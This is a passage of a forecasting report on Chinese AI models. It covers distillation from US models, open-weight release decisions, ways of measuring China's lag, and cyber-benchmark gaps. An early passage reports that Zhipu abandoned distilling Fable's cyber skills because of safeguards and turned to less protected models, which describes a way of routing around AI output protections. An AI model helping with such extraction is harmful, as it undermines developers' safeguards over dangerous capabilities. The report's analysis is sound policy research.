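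Kimi K3 provides a rough version of the test. According to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it came out 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, yet its benchmark scores taken at face value suggested that it had caught up. But scaling01 goes on to question those scores. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to be used in training either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. He also says that copied answers are only the start of a long process of filtering data and reinforcement learning. Moonshot must have done much of that work itself, though it could have distilled older Claude models.

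Cyberattack skills may test the copying explanation better than general ability does, because US companies guard them more closely. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because of the safeguards. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, both of which it judged to be less well protected. If Chinese models depend on copying, they should therefore be further behind in cyber than in mathematics. CAISI found that Kimi K3 was well behind the newest models in cyber, which fits that explanation but would also fit if Moonshot had put its effort elsewhere. CNAS sees the same ambiguity in Chinese models doing better on software repair than on abstract puzzles.

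A White House memo of April 2026 claimed that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gave the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model that outperforms the original must have gained some of its ability elsewhere. Copying probably makes the early stages of training cheaper, and the developers' own work probably accounts for much of the remaining progress.

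### After the October defences

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut distillers' extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90% to 99%. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts and put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and it can count only the extraction it detects. Even a 90% cut could leave a large amount of extraction. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and a tenth of that rate would take less than two months to exceed the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February.

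Within weeks, The Information, a US technology news site, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's Astra. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* attributes the claim to people with direct knowledge of the matter. The two companies had reportedly turned to OpenAI because of Anthropic's restrictions. No public technical evidence supports these claims.

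OpenAI has separately linked Moonshot to an earlier campaign. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI traced a core part of the activity, which began on 1 July, to people associated with Moonshot, and said it had shut down a network of more than 15,000 users by 28 July. The activity rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, after Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, so the requests made on those days could only have helped a later model.

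If the reports about Astra are right, P in the formula is the date when any US company first offers a strong model that is easy enough to distil, and one company's defences do little to delay that date. Open weights weaken the defences further, because developers can learn from one another's models. For instance, Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

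By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the lag might grow from between three and six months to nine months. It is too early to credit the October defences with any such change, because models released that autumn could still draw on answers their developers had collected over the summer. The new US restrictions on rented chips also tend to widen the lag. Artificial Analysis, whose index Tom's Hardware uses to compare models, had recently changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores.

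The models of 2027 should be more informative, especially if forecasters compare Chinese developers with one another. Moonshot rents its chips abroad and has been accused of heavy distillation, so if its next model were delayed, forecasters could not tell whether restrictions on chips or on distillation were the cause. A developer with its own chips would be a better test of the defences against distillation. If it fell behind while US companies kept their models well guarded, it had probably depended on those models. If it kept its usual pace, it had probably needed them less than Anthropic believes.

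## Which Chinese models were published with open weights, and why

A developer's methods, chips and access to other companies' models affect when it reaches a capability threshold. The date an open-weight model reaches that threshold also depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. Forecasters have to account for this decision because R1 was clearly not a one-off, and companies near the frontier can't be relied on to keep their best weights private. Some Chinese companies have kept their best models private, but others have published theirs within days of launch.

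Hugging Face, whose website hosts most published weights, reports in *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) that before R1, most Chinese companies kept their models closed and were still debating whether to open them. DeepSeek and Alibaba were already exceptions. A forecast that Chinese companies would generally keep their models closed would therefore have been fairly accurate for 2024.

In 2025, Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face to more than 100, and ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or ninefold. These counts include many small models, so they don't show whether companies were publishing their strongest ones.

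### The releases after R1

The table lists the main large models that Chinese developers published, with R1 for comparison. First access is when the developer first offered the model to the public under its own name. All the models are mixtures of experts, so the table gives each model's total parameters and the number it uses per token.

| Model | Developer | First access | Parameters: total / used per token | Licence | Days until weights |
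|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion / 37 billion | MIT | 0 |
| Qwen3 (largest published version) | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235 billion / 22 billion | Apache 2.0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | modified MIT | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | modified MIT | 0 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | February 2026 | 744 billion / 40 billion | MIT | 0 |
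| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | modified MIT | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 (Pro version) | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | MIT | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Moonshot's own | 11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Moonshot's own | 12 |

Four developers published eight large models in the 21 months after R1, five of them from Moonshot. Kimi K3 has more than four times as many parameters as R1. The South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot launched K2 with both a chat-ready version and the base model, which is suited to people who want to do their own training.

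### How Moonshot published Kimi K3

Fortune dates the unveiling of Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026 and Krywko dates it to 17 July, possibly because of time zones. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, called the model the company's most capable but acknowledged that it trailed the best private US models overall.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set. It also published a technical report and some of its training infrastructure, according to *China Focus* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The weights therefore came out 11 days after the launch, or 10 if the launch was on the 17th. In that time, Moonshot was the model's only seller, and the British and US government evaluators could examine the model before copies spread.

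The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted. That works out at

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / 2.8 × 10¹² parameters ≈ 4.5 bits per parameter

At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for training, the file would be about 5.6 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the smaller file. At the recent rent of $7.19 per chip-hour, the server would cost about $58 an hour, or $1,400 a day. Analysts told Reuters that few users were likely to host K3 themselves because of the cost, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*. But a well-funded criminal group could afford to, which matters more to a forecast of danger than how many ordinary users could.

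Moonshot followed almost the same timetable for its next model. It opened access on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the company published them on 4 November, 12 days after launch. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. These are only two cases, but they suggest that forecasters can take Moonshot's dated promises seriously.

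K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Once K3's weights were public in July, any company with enough computing power and skill could have attempted similar training. The US company Deep Cogito set a precedent by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 to make Cogito v2.1, which Hugging Face describes as the leading US open-weight model of November 2025. A published model could therefore fall short of a capability threshold on release and cross it after someone else trains it further.

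### What the licences allow

The MIT licence lets people use, change and resell a model with almost no conditions. The Apache 2.0 licence is similarly permissive and adds explicit rights to the developer's patents. Moonshot released K2, and later K2 Thinking, under the MIT licence with one extra clause. The clause required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently.

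Before K3's weights came out, The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* predicted similar terms, but Moonshot chose stricter ones. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page keeps the rule about displaying the name and adds a rule for companies that sell access to language models. Such a company must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to K3. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt. Both conditions also apply to K3.1 Pro.

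Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The rule probably lets Moonshot claim a share of those platforms' income. It also gives the US government more ways to interfere. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that courts might treat downloading a model as an exempt transfer of information. The government can block a contract with a Chinese company more easily than a download, for example by sanctioning Moonshot.

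These terms hardly affect the open-weight crossing date. A licence, or a US ban on contracts with Moonshot, could make K3 harder to buy from a reputable host, but people planning a cyberattack would ignore both and run their own copy.

### Why the companies publish

The most practical reason to publish weights is the shortage of chips. On 19 July, within three days of launching K3, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions. It blamed "unprecedented compute challenges" and wrote on X that K3 had "received far more love than we expected". Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a model run on computing capacity that other companies have paid for. By 27 July, seven providers were selling K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different hosts. Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on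 its own AI systems, which should help hosts in China that cannot get enough Nvidia chips.

Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights before the rush of users, so the July crunch did not cause the decision. Its history is better evidence of its motives. According to Interconnected, Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and the response was so poor that it decided to publish the weights of later generations. Few people in the United States had heard of the company until programmers found that its models were good and cheap. That attention is useful to a company raising money. A fundraising document seen by Reuters valued Moonshot at $30 billion in June 2026, and the company is preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong.

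Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, made a broader argument in a March 2026 interview with China Daily, which appears in BCCCI's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. He said sharing models could speed up innovation worldwide and give China "a distinct edge over more closed ecosystems". He expected open models to win if they became as capable as private ones, because more developers would build on them and more companies would distribute them. His prediction depends on open models catching up, and it gives a company less reason to publish a model that is clearly ahead of its rivals.

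In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave recruitment as a reason for publishing. He described publishing as more a matter of culture than of business, and said that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, which makes them more attracted to a company that publishes. A company could keep publishing for this reason even while it loses money by doing so, at least if it does not depend on outside investors.

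Publishing a model's weights can also win customers who distrust Chinese companies, because they can run the model on their own machines without sending the developer their data. Some foreign institutions have adopted Chinese models. A Singapore government programme chose Qwen for its latest regional model, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek, according to Xinhua. The agency also cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year.

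Some observers stress that Chinese models put pressure on US companies' prices. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that K3 costs much less than its US rivals, though more than other Chinese models. Moonshot then priced K3.1 Pro a third lower than K3, at $2 instead of $3 per million input tokens and $10 instead of $15 per million output tokens.

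Lower prices are a weak explanation for publishing, however, because a company can cut its prices while keeping its weights private. Publishing can push prices down further because other hosts can undercut the developer, but this hurts the developer too. Moonshot's new licence suggests the company wants to limit that competition or profit from it. Most providers on OpenRouter charged the same price as Moonshot when the weights came out.

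The Chinese government has also encouraged openness. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", and a conference statement endorsed open source as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Official approval makes publishing politically safer, but it can't explain why companies under the same government make different choices. Hugging Face thinks Chinese developers have behaved alike because they face similar constraints from computing power, cost and regulation, rather than because they agreed on a strategy.

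### The models they kept private

The earlier table includes only published models, so it makes Chinese companies look more open than they were. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in September 2025. It later offered Qwen3.6-Plus and the larger version of Qwen 4 only as services, and Zhipu did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. A forecast after R1 that Chinese companies would publish everything would have been wrong about all four models.

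Alibaba owns China's leading cloud business, and Interconnected explains that selling its most advanced Qwen model only through that cloud could bring in revenue and get customers used to the platform. Moonshot has no comparable cloud and almost certainly needs other providers to meet demand, which gives it a reason to publish its weights. But cloud size doesn't fully explain which companies publish, because Zhipu has no cloud business on Alibaba's scale and still kept GLM-5-Turbo private.

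A company that keeps one model private may still publish others. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Alibaba seemed to reconsider on 19 July, when it previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and said it planned to publish the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* noted that this Qwen model would be open-weight "for the first time in a while".

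Alibaba's announcement came only days after Moonshot launched K3, so competition may have influenced it, although Alibaba also owns a stake in Moonshot. Alibaba said only that it would publish the weights soon. Forecasters should rely less on that promise than on Moonshot's promises, which included dates.

Developers can also leave some abilities out of the models they publish. Moonshot, for instance, removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. Forecasters predicting a cyber threshold therefore have to consider which version of a model the developer will publish.

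### A probability and a delay for each developer

Forecasters need to estimate separately how likely each developer is to publish a given model and how long it will take. A simple starting point for the probability is the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record so that a short run of successes does not produce a forecast of 100%:

probability = (models published + 1) / (models considered + 2)

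Moonshot published all five of its models in the table, which gives an estimate of 6/7, or about 86%. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3, and the three K2 models are also closely related. If each family counts as one decision, Moonshot has published two out of two, and the estimate falls to 3/4, or 75%.

The same rule gives a much lower figure for Alibaba. The company published Qwen3 but not Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus or the larger Qwen 4, so the estimate is 2/6, or about 33%. That is probably too low for Qwen models in general, because three of the four were included here because Alibaba kept them private. It is a more reasonable guess for Alibaba's largest models, though the company's promise to publish Qwen3.8 is a reason to raise the estimate.

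These figures come from ordinary commercial releases, so they are weaker evidence about a model that its developer thinks is dangerous, or one so far ahead that the developer could charge high prices for exclusive access. Moonshot already earns money from its published models by charging hosts, but it is preparing to list its shares, and investors might prefer it to keep the next model private.

Whether a developer publishes its weights matters more than how long it waits to do so. Moonshot published K2's weights without delay and K3.1 Pro's after 12 days, a wait equal to about 6% of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed US ones on average. Even a two-month delay would matter less than a refusal to publish, unless another developer was about to release a similar model.

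A single developer can set the open-weight crossing date, so Alibaba could keep every large Qwen model private without changing that date if Moonshot or DeepSeek published an equally capable model. But the companies' decisions are not independent, because all of them could stop publishing at once if the Chinese government began to restrict open weights instead of encouraging them.

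## How far Chinese models are behind, and how the gap is measured

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail US ones vary. Epoch AI's average is seven months, while for Kimi K3 alone, scaling01 got about a month and a half from one index and about five months from another. The disagreement comes partly from the tests and partly from how people convert scores into months.

### Turning scores into months

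There are two ways to convert a gap in scores into a gap in time, which scaling01 calls backward-looking and forward-looking. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders reached the score of a follower's model. The forward-looking gap is how long followers take to reach the score of a leader's model.

R1 shows how far apart the answers can be. The scores below come from Epoch AI's edition of the ECI dated 1 September 2026.

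| Model | Released | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| R1 (May update) | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0 to 143.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 142.7 to 147.6 |

DeepSeek-R1's release put China one, four or seven months behind, depending on how the gap is measured. OpenAI's o1 had passed R1's score 34 days before R1 was released. R1 was the first Chinese model to match o1-preview, 130 days after that model's release. No Chinese model matched o1 until Qwen3-235B Thinking, 220 days after o1 was released.

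All three answers are correct, because they measure the same thing at different scores:

lag at score x = date a Chinese model first reached x − date a US model first reached x

The lag varies because scores rise in jumps. With o1, OpenAI raised the US record from 136.6 (o1-mini's score) to 142.7 in a single day, and R1 later scored about halfway between the two. The lag for a particular capability therefore depends on the score at which it appears. If a dangerous ability had appeared at 139, a Chinese model would have had it 34 days after a US one. If it had appeared at 142.5, the lag would have been 220 days. Forecasters can't know beforehand where a threshold will fall between two models, so they need a range of lags.

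The gap can also be measured against a trend line instead of individual releases. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of record-setting reasoning models, all of them American, and finds a rise of 14 points a year. The line reaches R1's score in mid-November 2024, 67 days before R1 came out. This estimate depends less on when particular models happened to be released, but a straight line can hide a real jump in scores.

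Small choices about what counts as a match also change the measured gap. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By that rule, the May update of R1 matched o1, which shortens the gap from 220 days to 162. Epoch AI says it counts back to the last time the best US model was no better than the best Chinese one. That would give 34 days for R1, yet Epoch AI reports a minimum gap of four months. It therefore seems to count from the release of the last US model that the Chinese model had matched, which gives 130 days for R1.

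The scores are uncertain. Even if the fitted line is exactly right, R1's confidence interval corresponds to a lag of between 39 and 130 days. R1's interval also overlaps with o1-preview's, so R1 may not have been the better model overall.

Scores also shift between editions. An edition with data to December 2025 put R1 at 139.3, o1-preview at 135.3 and o1 at 142.3, and these shifts hardly matter. But GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored 159.4 in one of Epoch AI's 2026 editions and 161.7 in the September edition. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about two months of progress.

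### How long Chinese developers took to match each US record

The September edition allows the forward-looking count to be repeated for later models. The table leaves out two small upgrades, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, and counts a Chinese model as a match only if it scores at least as high as the US model.

| US model | Released | ECI | First Chinese match | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | R1 | 130 |
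| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 116 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 217 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 161 |

The average gap is 194 days, or a little over six months. This is probably slightly too low, because it includes only the records that Chinese developers have already matched. By 1 September 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had gone 180 days without a Chinese match.

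Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers 2023 to 2025 and weights every day equally, so it includes the long waits between Chinese releases, when the lag grows by a day each day. It also includes the slow start. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months, and the 14 months ran from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when Epoch AI judged that a Chinese model had surpassed it. In the September edition, the first Chinese model to score higher than GPT-4 is Qwen2.5-72B, released 18 months after GPT-4.

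### Chinese models and open-weight models

Many published estimates compare open-weight models with private ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind, and later put the average since January 2026 at four months. These gaps are much shorter than seven months, mostly because of the period they cover. The four-month average leaves out 2023 and 2024, when the gaps were longest.

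Epoch AI notes that the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones closely resembles the lag of Chinese models behind US ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the best US models don't. The two lags were less alike before R1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4's score in July 2024, 58 days before Qwen2.5-72B did, so the open-weight lag was then shorter than the Chinese one. By contrast, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140.7 in August 2025, four points below the Qwen model Alibaba had published 11 days earlier.

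The Chinese lag can also be shorter than the open-weight lag, if a Chinese company keeps its best model private. Qwen3.7-Max matched Gemini 3 Pro after 182 days, but Alibaba appears not to have released its weights. The first downloadable model at that level was Kimi K3, whose weights came out 251 days after Gemini 3 Pro. For forecasting the open-weight crossing date, the relevant lag was therefore more than two months longer than the Chinese lag.

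Epoch AI also reports that the open-weight gap has averaged 8 points since January 2026, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, but Epoch AI gives a lag of four months. The two figures are compatible because US progress was unusually fast between October 2025 and April 2026, when the record rose by 11.4 points. At that rate, about 21 points a year, 8 points take less than five months. A backward-looking lag can therefore shrink while the followers fall further behind in points. If the leaders have just sped up and the followers have not, the followers will need longer than the lag to catch up.

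Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the September 2026 edition of its report on open-source AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a person takes to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but Epoch AI reached a similar estimate using a different method.

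The most optimistic account of China's position is Stanford University's April 2026 AI Index, which found that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But the figures in Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of the article show that the gap grew. R1 was 0.4% behind o1 in February 2025, and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, was 2.7% behind Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

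The percentages are hard to interpret anyway. They seem to come from ratings based on users' votes, like those on Chatbot Arena, where the zero point is arbitrary. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that a voter prefers the stronger model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

A 40-point lead is small for someone choosing a chatbot. It does not show how many months ago a US model had the Chinese model's abilities, and casual questions may not reveal a difference that matters for research or hacking.

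### Why Kimi K3 looked closer on one index than another

Moonshot tested K3 on 35 benchmarks at launch. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or carrying out tasks as an agent, and scaling01 points out that none tested long inputs or serious mathematics beyond a few general collections. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

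The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that compares models for customers, also gives a lot of weight to the tasks K3 is good at, with agent tasks and short programming problems making up 58% of it at the time. K3 came third on the index, and scaling01 calculated a backward-looking lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, which covers a wider range of tests and adjusts for their difficulty, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

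scaling01 worked from a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3. Epoch AI's September edition raised this to 157.3 but left K3 between the same two US models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag did not change. The confidence interval is wide, however. On Epoch AI's fitted line, it corresponds to a lag of anywhere from three to seven months.

The ECI is the better guide to general ability, but neither index suits every purpose. If a model is one or two months behind on agent tasks and much further behind in mathematics, the smaller gap is the relevant one for someone worried about software agents. scaling01 accepts that K3 was comparable to the best US models at programming.

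Neither index score accounts for what a model costs to run. scaling01 argues that this makes the gap look too small, because K3 is very large and reasons less efficiently than its US rivals. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. These prices include profit margins, so they don't measure how much computing power each model needs, but they don't suggest that K3 was too expensive to compete.

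### Tuned models and moving scales

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes mild tuning to benchmarks as standard practice and says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. Zhipu probably cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because the scores affect its share price and it needs to keep raising money.

Developers have had less chance to prepare for a new set of tests, so its results give a rough check on the gap. In August 2026, K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 both had 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three behind Claude Opus 5 and seven ahead of GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On version 4.3 of the index, introduced in September, Opus 5 has 51 points and GLM-5.2 has 39, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. K3 dropped to 44, seven behind Opus 5, based on its successor's score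 in kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

| Model | August 2026 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 39 | −14 |

The gap between K3 and Opus 5 grew from three points to seven, although neither model had changed. Tuning to the old tests could explain this, but so could a real weakness that the old tests had missed. The new version includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model works through the command line, and K3 scored only 13% on it.

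K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on that test three months later, ahead of OpenAI's Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot may have trained the model to be a better agent, to do well on this kind of test, or both. K3.1 Pro entered the index at 55 points in October, behind Opus 5.5 (58) and two other US models (56 each). By November its score was 47, but the index had changed again, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

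Even a constant gap in points can mislead. The comparisons below show scores on the index for the best open-weight model and the strongest private model listed with it. The February scores come from *GLM-5 Scales Up* and the April scores from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

| 2026 | Best open-weight model | Strongest private model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GLM-5: 50 | Claude Opus 4.6: 53 | 3 |
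| April | Kimi K2.6: 54 | GPT-5.5: 60 | 6 |
| August | Kimi K3: 60 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 3 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 3 |

The tests changed between August and October, so three points in August do not represent the same amount of ability as three points in October. The October row also lists K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although people could not download it until about two weeks later.

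### Models that exist before their release

All these lags start from the date a company announces or releases a model, which can be well after training ended. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at about 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. If that estimate is right, Anthropic may have had a model of that level two months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the first model in Epoch AI's table to reach 161.

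Mythos Preview makes little difference to K3's backward-looking lag, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level by early March. It matters more for forward-looking estimates. scaling01 extrapolated the recent trends of individual developers and expected Moonshot to reach a score of 161 about 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's announcement, and Zhipu after 8.8 months. A line through all the Chinese records gave 11 months. Counting from February would add six weeks to each figure.

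Chinese companies also hold models back before release, so the delays would partly cancel out if the gap were measured using internal dates for both countries. scaling01 suspects that US companies spend longer on safety testing, which could hide about a month of their lead. Nobody outside the companies has the dates needed to check this.

### The record from R1 to November 2026

The September edition of the ECI can also be used to calculate the backward-looking lag for each major Chinese advance. "Since a US model passed it" is the time counted from the release of the first US model with a higher score, and "behind the US trend" is the lag relative to Epoch AI's fitted line.

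| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Days since a US model passed it | Days behind the US trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 34 | 67 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 100 | 124 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 204 | 193 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 173 | 221 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 140 | 223 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 133 | 156 |

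By both measures, R1 was closer to the frontier than any of the later models. The lag then grew to six or seven months around the end of 2025 and fell to about five with K3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and an update of DeepSeek's V4 Pro came within about two points of K3 during the next four weeks, so K3 was not an isolated case.

Whether Chinese models are catching up depends on the starting date. From R1 to K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year, slower than the US rate of 14. Measured from DeepSeek-V3, which came out 25 days before R1, it rose by nearly 16 points a year, faster than the US rate. These trends are therefore poor evidence that the gap is either narrowing or widening.

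The gap kept changing in jumps after K3. hn.cz's *Čínské překvapení* reports that the US lead had grown for two months before K3.1 Pro arrived. Once K3.1 Pro's weights were released, the open-weight gap on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 12 points to 3. By late November, lower scores on the revised index and a forecast in Tom's Hardware that the lag might grow to nine months suggested the gap was widening again, but the revised scores are not comparable with October's.

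The lag over the whole period is best described as fairly steady, with jumps. A sensible first estimate is that a Chinese model will match a new US model's general ability in about six months. Past matches on the ECI took between four and nine months.

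## What tests show about dangerous capabilities in Chinese models

Chinese models' lag of about six months in general ability is useful to forecasters only if dangerous abilities lag by a similar amount. The best evidence is on cyberattacks, with much less on biology. In 2025, Chinese models were much worse at hacking than would be expected from their exam scores. By September 2026, testers had found that a downloadable Chinese model built working attacks about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months before the Chinese model's release.

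### Exam questions and hacking exercises

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models and concluded that they lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In December it published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it had tested in November, beside those of R1 and several other models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, R1 scored 87.5% and GPT-5 89.8%. On Cybench, where a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, R1 scored 16.7% and GPT-5 73.5%.

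GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so o1 is a fairer comparison. CAISI's predecessor had found that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, which appear to be the same ones R1 was given. R1 matched o1 in mathematics but, if so, solved little more than a third as many of the exercises. The two tests may have allowed different numbers of attempts, so the comparison is rough.

K2 Thinking, released ten months after R1, scored 40.0% on the cyber benchmark Cybench, although it had overtaken o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 49.5% on Cybench. A forecaster who assumed that the first downloadable model to reach a given level of hacking skill would be Chinese could therefore have been wrong in 2025. But the ranking reversed on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, where K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and gpt-oss 42.2%.

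Percentages can also hide differences between strong models, because scores bunch together near 100%. Comparing odds reduces this problem. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the share of tasks a model solves. On Cybench, GPT-5's odds were 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.77, about 14 times R1's odds of 0.167 / 0.833 ≈ 0.20. The table shows the same calculation for later models, using Cybench for the first two rows and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult exercises, for the others. The later scores come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

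| Chinese model / US model | GPQA (science questions) | Ratio of odds | Hacking exercises | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 / GPT-5 | 72.6% / 86.9% | 2.5 | 16.7% / 73.5% | 14 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking / GPT-5 | 83.8% / 86.9% | 1.3 | 40.0% / 73.5% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro / GPT-5.5 | 90.4% / 95.5% | 2.3 | 32% / 70.5% | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.2 / GPT-5.5 | 91.4% / 95.5% | 2.0 | 39.3% / 70.5% | 3.7 |

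CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the exercises. In every row, the US model leads by more in hacking than in science, so near-equal scores on science exam questions do not imply near-equal scores in hacking.

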